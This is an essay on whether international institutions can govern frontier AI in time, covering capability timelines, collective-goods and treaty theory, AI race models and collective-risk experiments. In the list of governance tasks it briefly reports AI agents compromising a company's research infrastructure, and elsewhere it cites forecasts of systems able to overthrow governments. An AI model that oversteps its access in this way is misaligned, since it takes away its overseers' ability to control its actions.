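# Can International Institutions Govern Frontier AI in Time?

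## What the question asks, and how short the time may be

International governance of frontier AI is the attempt by states to jointly manage the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems write software, carry out research tasks and answer questions in almost any field, unlike programs built for one job, such as reading medical scans. A handful of companies build frontier systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. "Frontier" covers only the most capable systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year is an ordinary product soon afterwards.

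Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Some of the people who build frontier AI expect it to become transformative within a few years, which is why it matters so much whether institutions can act "in time."

The risks cross borders for several reasons. A company in California can sell access to a model in a hundred countries on the same day. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. Thieves can copy unpublished weights too. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed the researcher of that name, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano wants the companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their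 weights and research secrets. Otherwise, on this view, China could steal a system far beyond human ability while an American company was still developing it, and the company could then no longer risk slowing down even if it saw its models going wrong. Malicious code or an engineered pathogen can also start in one country and do damage in another. And a state that restrains its own companies bears the whole burden while every other state shares the added safety, so each has a reason to wait for the rest.

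An international institution is a body or a standing set of rules that states create. Some, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, have inspectors and a budget, while others, like the G7 group of rich democracies, have no charter or permanent staff. A treaty is a binding agreement that creates obligations under international law only for the states that accept it, and only once it enters into force, usually after a set number of them have ratified it. Much diplomacy produces something weaker, such as a declaration that a government can later ignore without breaking any law.

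A collective good, also called a public good, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it. One example is a reliable way to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Once its makers publish it, every government can use it, so each would rather another government paid to develop it.

### What an institution might do

"Govern" covers a number of different jobs. Seven come up repeatedly:

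- Shared science: gathering and judging the evidence on what AI can do and where it is dangerous, so that governments at least argue from the same facts.
- Standards: common definitions and methods, for instance on how a developer should test a model before release or guard its weights.
- Incident warnings, through a standing line (an incident channel) by which governments tell each other of serious AI accidents and attacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an event of the kind: in July 2026 the company discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service on which it trained them.
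- Testing of advanced models by government bodies, often under the name of AI safety or security institutes, which can pool their methods and results.
- Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Many ideas for it start from compute, the computing power that AI needs, because the specialised chips sit in large data centres that inspectors could count and visit.
- Limits on development: agreed ceilings on what anyone may build, or conditions that a developer must meet before going further.
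- Sharing of benefits, such as access to models, compute or income for countries that build no frontier AI themselves.

The answer may depend on what the institutions are asked to do. Two governments can open a channel for AI incidents if each names an office and has someone there to take calls. A limit on AI development requires the consent of every state whose companies could break it, a way to check compliance, and a rule written so that developers can't avoid it by shifting their work.

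OpenAI has faced that last difficulty internally. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. The following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while computing power for other classes rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. These figures cover only one week and one kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Still, they suggest that a treaty restricting one class of model would face the same problem, and OpenAI concluded that talks about the pace of AI should address where restricted computing power goes next.

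### How much time there may be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, and report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR (2026) had calculated slower growth, with horizons doubling every 196.5 days over its whole record, or every 130.8 days since 2023.

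AI companies hope to turn this ability on AI research itself. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a company's target for its own product. People still set the research priorities, and OpenAI's data show that they had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also conceded that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without people.

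Some outside forecasters expect the change sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that all of the group's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that within a year, without such a slowdown, there could be a system powerful enough to overthrow a government.

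Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument draws on mathematics, where models went in about three years from unreliable addition to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, without showing much ability to ask new questions or open new fields. Patel concedes that this is a serious gap in mathematics, because the purpose of the subject is understanding. An AI company, however, mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and it can find out by running the experiment. Patel therefore argues that the persistent, well-read problem-solving at which models already excel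 would achieve more in AI research than it has in mathematics.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI can keep improving AI with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, in a loop that runs through many orders of magnitude before it fades. He thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence and puts the chance of such a loop in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion, puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

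How short the time may be seems to depend mostly on how much of AI research has checkable answers, and the evidence so far is mixed. METR's latest tests included some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff did not find a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's study of Anthropic points the other way. Lifland and colleagues summarise it as finding that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot examine most of the basis for that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR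 found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. A government that wants to know how long it has is in the same position unless it can compel disclosure.

The short forecasts have also held up better than their critics might expect. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with their own 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the pace they predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By July they had revised that to about 75 percent. An error of that size delays their dates by a year or two, not decades. Erdil's median of 2040 leaves time for a slow treaty, but someone who holds it and also sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of explosive change within three years cannot safely plan for 2040 alone.

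### Three delays, and what they cost

States need time to reach an agreement, bring it into force and make it work. Reaching agreement means deciding to negotiate, settling a text and adopting it. A treaty may then have to wait until enough parliaments ratify it. Making it work means hiring staff, writing test procedures, passing national laws and getting inspectors access to sites. An informal understanding between two governments needs no ratification, and the parties to a treaty can agree to apply it provisionally while they wait, but no arrangement avoids the third delay entirely. Past treaties differ enormously in how long these steps took, and measuring only to the signing always understates the total.

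If one takes METR's trend at face value, and time horizons double every *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies them by 2 to the power *t*/*d*. The first column of results below uses the 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026, and the other two use METR's January estimates, converted from days to months.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
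| 5 months | 2.6 times longer | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 18 times | 7 times |
| 36 months | about 1,000 times | about 330 times | about 48 times |

If the trend continues at the fastest rate from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks, after five months. After 18 months it would reach about five months of full-time work, and after 36 months about 14 working years. That last figure is hardly a prediction, because it is far longer than any task testers have timed a person doing.

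The estimated doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Small errors also grow with the delay. Over 36 months, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a thousandfold rise, but one 10 percent longer gives a rise of about 550-fold, and one 10 percent shorter gives about 2,200-fold.

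It is less certain what a longer horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system with a horizon a thousand times longer is not necessarily a thousand times more capable, let alone a thousand times more dangerous.

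The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the measure overstates what AI can do. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research work, where tasks are messier. At a stricter standard of 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times longer than Google's. But a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each would give institutions about 18 more months. They would have considerably longer if OpenAI's real-world horizon kept growing far more slowly than the extrapolations predict, as Naam found it did between June and October, but five months of data from one company cannot show whether it will.

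Because the dates are so uncertain, "in time" needs a definition that does not depend on any one forecast. An arrangement works in time if it performs a named task before the capability it targets is in wide use. An incident channel for AI-driven hacking would meet this standard if officials were exchanging warnings on it before large numbers of people could buy or download models that break into well-defended networks. A signed treaty does not meet it while its inspectorate has no staff.

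The standard is stricter for some tasks than for others. It is strict for sharing benefits, which loses comparatively little by coming late, since a country can still gain from access to models that others have used for years. It is lenient for limits on development. Christiano argues that people might already have little chance of controlling a system that a company had trained entirely inside a data centre. A limit on such a system would have to take effect before the company built it, well before any wide use.

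## What the theory of collective goods predicts

Whether states act that early depends partly on what they gain by it. Economists developed the theory of collective goods to explain why people contribute too little to shared goods such as defence and clean air. If the theory is right, some tasks in AI governance should be fairly easy for an international institution, while others will fail unless somebody changes what states gain by taking part.

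A collective good is available even to people who don't pay for it. In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson based the modern definition on a second condition, that one person's consumption leaves no less for anyone else. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, illustrates both conditions with star-gazing in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower doesn't diminish a neighbour's, and when a town dims its lights, everybody nearby sees better.

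Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is not enough to make a group act, because each member is tempted to rely on the others' contributions, which economists call free riding. He thought large groups were less likely to act than small ones.

### Ten states and a unit of safety

Suppose ten states can each buy a unit of AI safety, such as a research programme whose results everyone can use. A unit costs its buyer 4 and is worth 1 to each of the ten states. Each unit is therefore worth 10 to the group, but its buyer gets back only 1 and ends up 3 worse off. That holds whatever the other nine do, so nobody buys and every state ends with 0. If all ten bought, each would pay 4, receive 10 and come out 6 ahead. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player has a reason to hold back but everyone is worse off when they all do.

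Now suppose that a unit of safety is still worth 10 in total, but one large state gets half of that value and the other nine share the rest. The large state pays 4 and receives 5, so it gains 1 by providing the unit alone. It does so without a treaty or promises from the other nine, who ride free.

The large state will still stop too soon. If a second unit is worth half as much as the first, the world would gain 5 from it, but the large state's share would be only 2.5, so it won't pay the 4 that the unit costs. The United States might well pay for tests of whether AI models help people build weapons, because so many of the possible victims are American, but still pay for fewer tests than the world needs.

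### Why some goods are easier than others

In this example, each state's contribution adds to everyone else's. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, pointed out in 1983 that many shared goods don't work like that. He imagined a round island whose residents each maintain the sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so one careless resident can flood everybody, however high the others build. That makes flood protection a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the most successful single effort counts.

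Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) covers these two kinds as well as summed effort. It also adds mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and coordination, where they agree on what to do.

Best-shot goods are often the easiest to supply. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and the whole world now uses them. A country will supply such a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. If no single country's benefit is that large but their combined benefit is, they have to pool their money, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN. These goods are underfunded when the people who would benefit are poor. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of global medical research money went to the illnesses that make up 90 percent of the disease burden of the world's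 poorest people.

A weakest-link good requires effort from every country. Disease eradication is an example, because a disease that survives in one country can spread from there again. Each country may still benefit from contributing. By one estimate that Barrett uses, eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country to eliminate the disease would have gained a lot, because it could then stop vaccinating. Yet voluntary contributions came in slowly and in small amounts, even when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa, and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett thinks governments mostly failed to see how good the investment was. Countries can therefore fail to provide a weakest-link good even when free riding is not much of a problem.

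When a collective good depends on the sum of countries' efforts, as reducing pollution does, it tends to get some contributions but too few. If one country cuts its pollution more, others may respond by cutting theirs less. The first country's factories may also lose business to factories in countries with weaker rules, which economists call leakage.

Coordination is much easier, because each state wants to do what the others are doing. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 to match Spain, and Sweden did so in 1967 to match its neighbours, both without being forced. In slides on climate negotiations, Barrett (2016) calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination".

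Negotiators can sometimes turn a problem of restraint into one of coordination, where each party has more reason to comply as others do. From the 1920s, governments tried to limit how much oil tankers could flush into the sea, but nobody could check. In the 1970s they instead required separate tanks for ballast water, which a port official can see. As more ports turned away ships without them, owners had more reason to install them, and by 2003 the treaty's members accounted for almost 97 percent of the world's tonnage. An AI treaty could similarly set rules for chips and data centres instead of for what developers do inside them.

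These categories fit the main AI tasks roughly as follows.

| Task | Kind of good | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and tests for dangerous abilities | Close to best shot | A rich state or a small group pays, but not enough |
| Preventing the theft or release of a dangerous model | Weakest link | Everyone is as exposed as the least careful state allows |
| Slowing development | Mutual restraint | Each state wants the others to slow down, so an agreement needs enforcement |
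| Common test methods and formats for warnings | Coordination | States conform once enough others have |

The fit is not exact. One laboratory can discover how to make a model safer, but every developer of dangerous models then has to use the method, which is a weakest-link problem. Prevention also gets harder as more states have dangerous models to secure. If each state has a 95 percent chance of keeping its models secure, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is about 90 percent with two states and about 60 percent with ten. Few countries today have developers who could release a frontier model, but more will if training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper.

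A more basic objection is that a slowdown in AI may not count as a collective good. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) argues that Barrett stretches the idea too far, for instance by counting a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning as a collective good. Anomaly thinks the theory works for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, but not for those that are desirable only according to some moral view. By that test, a slowdown is a collective good only among governments that fear what happens without it. A government that thinks the danger is small and the economic gains are large stays out because it disagrees, not to free ride, and better treaty design won't resolve that disagreement.

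### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty, and a state that has joined can usually leave after giving notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond.

Suppose that some of the ten states form a treaty whose members buy a unit each whenever that leaves the members better off. With five members, each pays 4 and receives 5. If one leaves, the remaining four would pay 4 and receive 4, so they have no reason to continue, and the state that left loses its gain of 1. But a sixth state has no reason to join, because it receives 5 for nothing outside the treaty and would be left with only 2 inside it, after receiving 6 and paying 4. The treaty therefore stops at five members and achieves half of the possible gain, 30 out of 60.

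With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, the treaty still has only five members and now achieves 5 percent of the possible gain. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found a similar result with two models. In one, states decide once whether to join. In the other, they deal with each other indefinitely and can renegotiate. In both models, treaties do little to improve on having no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

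Yet plenty of treaties have far more than five members. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett explains that negotiators can get every state to join by asking for less. The members' main threat against a state that leaves is to cut their own efforts, which hurts them too. The more a treaty demands, the more a state gains by quitting, so the threat has to be larger, and the members become less willing to carry it out. Negotiators who want every state to join therefore have to lower the demands until the threat is believable. The resulting treaty is broad but shallow, and every member still free rides a little.

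Barrett argues that states may be promising only what they would have done anyway. If so, some legal scholars are wrong to conclude that punishments are unnecessary because states nearly always keep their treaties. He also finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most, because large gains require large sacrifices, which take large punishments to enforce. For AI, this suggests that a broad treaty on principles or information will come long before one on limits.

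Trade penalties can change the result. In the ten-state example, a state always gains 3 by staying out, because it saves 4 and loses only the 1 that its own unit would have brought it. Suppose each member imposes trade limits that cost an outsider 0.5, ignoring any cost to the members themselves. With five members, an outsider would lose only 2.5 and so stays out, but with seven it would lose 3.5, so all the remaining states want to join. The prisoners' dilemma then becomes a problem of getting enough states to join at the start.

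The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. It took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The threat of trade restrictions was believable because, without them, production could have moved to outsiders, and members would have lost both the business and the environmental benefit. Rich countries also paid poorer countries' compliance costs.

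But the ozone problem was unusually easy. A US government analysis found that halving US emissions would bring the country benefits worth 65 times the cost, even if no other country acted. Anomaly adds that the chemicals, unlike fossil fuels, had cheap substitutes. Trade penalties have been less effective at protecting Atlantic tuna. Members of the tuna convention restricted trade, but the convention had only about 35 parties, so countries that ignored it could sell elsewhere. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade limits strong enough to matter may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

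The economist William Nordhaus proposed a related idea for climate change, a club whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, suggests that such a club could grow as other countries adopt its policies to join. An AI club could offer advanced chips or access to the best models, which would give most countries a reason to join. China would have much less reason because it has its own developers and a large home market, but its participation matters most for a limit on development.

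### One leading state, or a few

The large state in the ten-state example paid on its own. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied this idea to the world economy in *The World in Depression* (1973), arguing that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the system and the United States would not. Others developed this into hegemonic stability theory, the claim that international cooperation needs a dominant state. The reason, according to the political scientist Robert Keohane in *The demand for international regimes* (1982), is that a large actor has more incentive than a small one both to provide collective goods and to organise others to provide them.

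Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, replied that this is only a special case. The theory assumes that the good is public and that states can't act together. If they can, the decline of the dominant state may even leave the world better off. Suppose we change the example so that two states each get 3 from every unit and the other eight share 4. Neither will pay 4 for a unit alone. If each agrees to buy one unit as long as the other does, each pays 4 and receives 6. Two states with large stakes can therefore supply a good that neither would supply alone, and they have more reason to continue than a single leader whose share is shrinking.

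Joanne Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), reviews another criticism of the theory, that some goods it treats as public can be withheld from outsiders. AI has many such goods. A government can publish a test for everyone to use, but it can also share its best models and chips only with its friends. These goods are easier to fund because outsiders can't free ride. They also let the leading states ask for something in return for their leadership, which smaller countries may resent.

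### When the parties are racing

In the examples so far, a state that holds back loses only money. But it could lose far more if the first country with transformative AI comes to dominate the rest, as the state may expect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this situation.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers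 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team maximises its expected payoff but doesn't know its own ability or anyone else's. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also adds an equal amount of danger in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their hostility increases. It rises with *µ*, because a high *µ* means that ability decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

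Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When the importance of ability (*µ*) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Among five teams that know nobody's ability, including their own, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent at *µ* = 2.

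Information about rivals can make the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. This matters for institutions because governments learn from shared tests and inspections how far along their rivals are. But even within this model, when enmity is low and teams differ little in ability, the race can be safer if teams know about each other than if each knows only about itself.

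Later work is more favourable to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Robert Trager and colleagues, models states choosing between safety and performance. Information about rivals can lower the risk, because a state that overestimates its rival may rush needlessly and one that learns it is far behind may give up. It raises the risk when states discover that they are nearly level. On balance, the race is safer when states know each other's abilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide who wins. Someone who shares Ege Erdil's doubts about runaway improvement in AI therefore has more reason to favour shared testing than someone who expects, as Daniel Kokotajlo does, that a short lead could soon become huge.

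*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the race. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they choose whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely. Each state again maximises its expected payoff, where winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, which is always better than a disaster. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk, which gives both states a reason to wait.

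One result is that a state behind in the race waits if it is not very hostile or has little chance of winning. If it hates the thought of losing and is close enough to win by gambling, it deploys a technology it barely understands, and the leader may also rush to end the race first. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without gambling. Export controls on chips could therefore make a race safer by leaving China hopelessly behind, or more dangerous by leaving it just close enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating this as advice to manage the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

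Safety research can also backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful version it can build when each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If research brings that risk just under 17 percent, both deploy that version at every stage, and the overall danger goes up. Reducing the risk further lowers the overall danger again. These results cover only the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real states could do worse. A government that funds safety research as an easy best-shot good may therefore also need an agreement on restraint.

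Nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, or *µ* for any AI laboratory. The models also leave out arrangements that might change the race, such as inspection. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft by Stafford and Trager, considers one such arrangement, in which a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement. But when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow, and the gap may move out of that range before a long negotiation ends.

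### Why the job falls to states

Free riding also happens within countries, where governments have largely learned to deal with it. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that everyone prefers peace to a war of all against all, but no one will lay down arms alone, so it is rational to set up a government that forces everyone to keep the peace. Michael Taylor, a political theorist who criticises this argument, notes in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* that most economists who write about public goods still accept its core.

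Applied to AI, the argument is that a state can tax people to fund research that no company could sell, compel developers to hand over test results or secure their model weights, and bind rivals equally. Suppose three companies in one country would each slow down if the other two did. They may abandon a promise to do so as soon as a competitor has a good quarter, and competition law may forbid the promise anyway. A statute would bind all three at once, along with any newcomer. Some AI companies have asked governments for such rules.

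A government can end a race among its own companies but still race other governments, with more money and more secrecy. A law that slows all American companies does nothing to slow Chinese ones, and governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. Stafford and colleagues recount that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The calculation was flawed, but some worry lasted until the first test. The United States had begun the project partly from fear of a German bomb, but it went ahead with the test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

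Companies also hold most of the relevant knowledge. Officials can't write a sensible limit on a system they don't understand, and even METR's review of Anthropic rested largely on evidence that outsiders could not examine. Some collective goods also don't need a state to provide them. The March of Dimes, a private charity, funded the research behind both polio vaccines. AI companies can likewise develop and publish safety methods, and may do it better than a ministry would.

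These objections narrow the case for states but don't defeat it. A company can choose to supply a best-shot good, but it can't make a careless competitor guard its weights, and its own restraint gives rivals a chance to get ahead. Preventing dangerous releases and slowing development require the power to compel others, which only the state has inside a country. A government can hire or demand expertise, but a company can't acquire the power to bind its competitors. Between countries, though, the theory offers no substitute for self-enforcing agreements.

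### What changes with more than two leading states

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Under the theory, this may be the most encouraging fact for limiting frontier development, because Barrett describes a huge qualitative difference between a prisoners' dilemma with two players and one with three.

When two states each get 3 from a unit and one stops paying, the other is left paying 4 for 3. It will then stop too, so its threat to do so is credible. If the same stake is spread over four states, each gets 1.5 from a unit and receives 6 for its 4 while all four pay. But if one stops, each of the other three still receives 4.5 for its 4. They would rather continue than punish the defector at their own expense, and the defector knows it. Something like this happened with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which other countries went on to implement after the United States stayed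 out.

The prediction that the leading states can hold each other to a deal weakens as more states reach the frontier. So does the hope that a small group will pay for expensive goods, since each member's share of the benefit shrinks. In most versions of the race models, extra competitors add danger. Other predictions hardly depend on how many leaders there are. States will want common test formats whether there are two leaders or six, and a deal between Washington and Beijing can't by itself prevent dangerous releases once developers elsewhere can make the same models.

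Even two states need to expect future dealings with each other in order to cooperate. In the example, each gains 2 a round while both contribute. A state that cheats gets 3 once and then nothing, because the other stops contributing. Each state therefore does better by keeping the deal as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Most trade and environmental agreements should meet that condition easily, but a race for transformative AI may not. If either government believes that a lead of a few months would settle the contest for good, it doesn't expect a next round, so the threat of losing future cooperation won't deter it from cheating.

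## How people behave in experiments and crisis exercises

The predictions about free riding and races assume that governments work out what each choice will bring them. Some researchers have tested parts of the theory by paying people to play similar games. Others have put officials and experts through simulated AI crises, which are closer to real politics but produce results that are harder to quantify.

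### Paying together to avert a loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind, described in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability they knew in advance.

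A player who paid €2 every round in a successful group kept €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each player risked losing all €40, and the average amount kept depended on the chance of loss.

| Chance of loss if the fund fell short | Average kept if nobody paid | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Success was clearly worth its price only in the 90 percent version, and half of the groups failed even there. Most of them missed narrowly, so their players had spent almost as much as those in successful groups and would probably lose the rest of their money too. In the 10 percent version, groups ended up with more money on average if nobody paid, so those failures are not evidence of selfishness.

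A government that puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10 percent may have more reason to act than the students did. They could lose only the cash they had been given, while a 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills millions could justify a large sacrifice. Still, the results suggest that governments will make sacrifices for safety only if they believe they would probably lose more by failing, and some of them don't believe that about AI. The sample was also small. Five successes in ten groups are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.

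Later versions of the game made the players less alike or let them communicate. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 percent version and compared it with groups whose members started with anything from €20 to €60. The players did not share the effort fairly, which is a bad sign for frontier AI, where two countries hold most of the resources. Communication is more promising. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. The messages helped willing players keep paying when the group had fallen behind and failure looked likely, but made no difference to committed free riders.

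### When nobody knows where the danger begins

All of Milinski's groups knew that €120 would make them safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when players don't know how much is enough. They found that fear of crossing a known danger point made cooperation almost certain, even if players didn't know how bad the damage would be, but that cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger point lay. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell the players that the game was about the climate, so the result may apply to other shared dangers.

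In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then measured how much uncertainty groups could face and still cooperate. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

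In one version, the group needed exactly 150 chips, or 15 each, so the players had to buy some expensive chips. In the other four versions, a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had bought their chips, from a range centred on 150. Each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

The theory predicts that players' behaviour will change sharply once the range exceeds a certain width. Suppose the others have bought enough chips to bring the group near the top of the range, and a player is considering one more expensive chip. If the range is 145 to 155, that chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. The chip also returns €0.05 to the player, who therefore gets €1.55 for €1 and should buy it. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip reduces the chance by only 5 percentage points, so the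 player gets €0.80 for €1 and should stop. The group's ten members would gain €8 between them from that chip, but no member has a reason to buy it. The players are back in this prisoners' dilemma whenever the range is more than 15.8 chips wide.

| Chips needed | What one more €1 chip brings its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
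| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30 percent chance | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None, though one group cut its risk by 7 percent | 18 percent |

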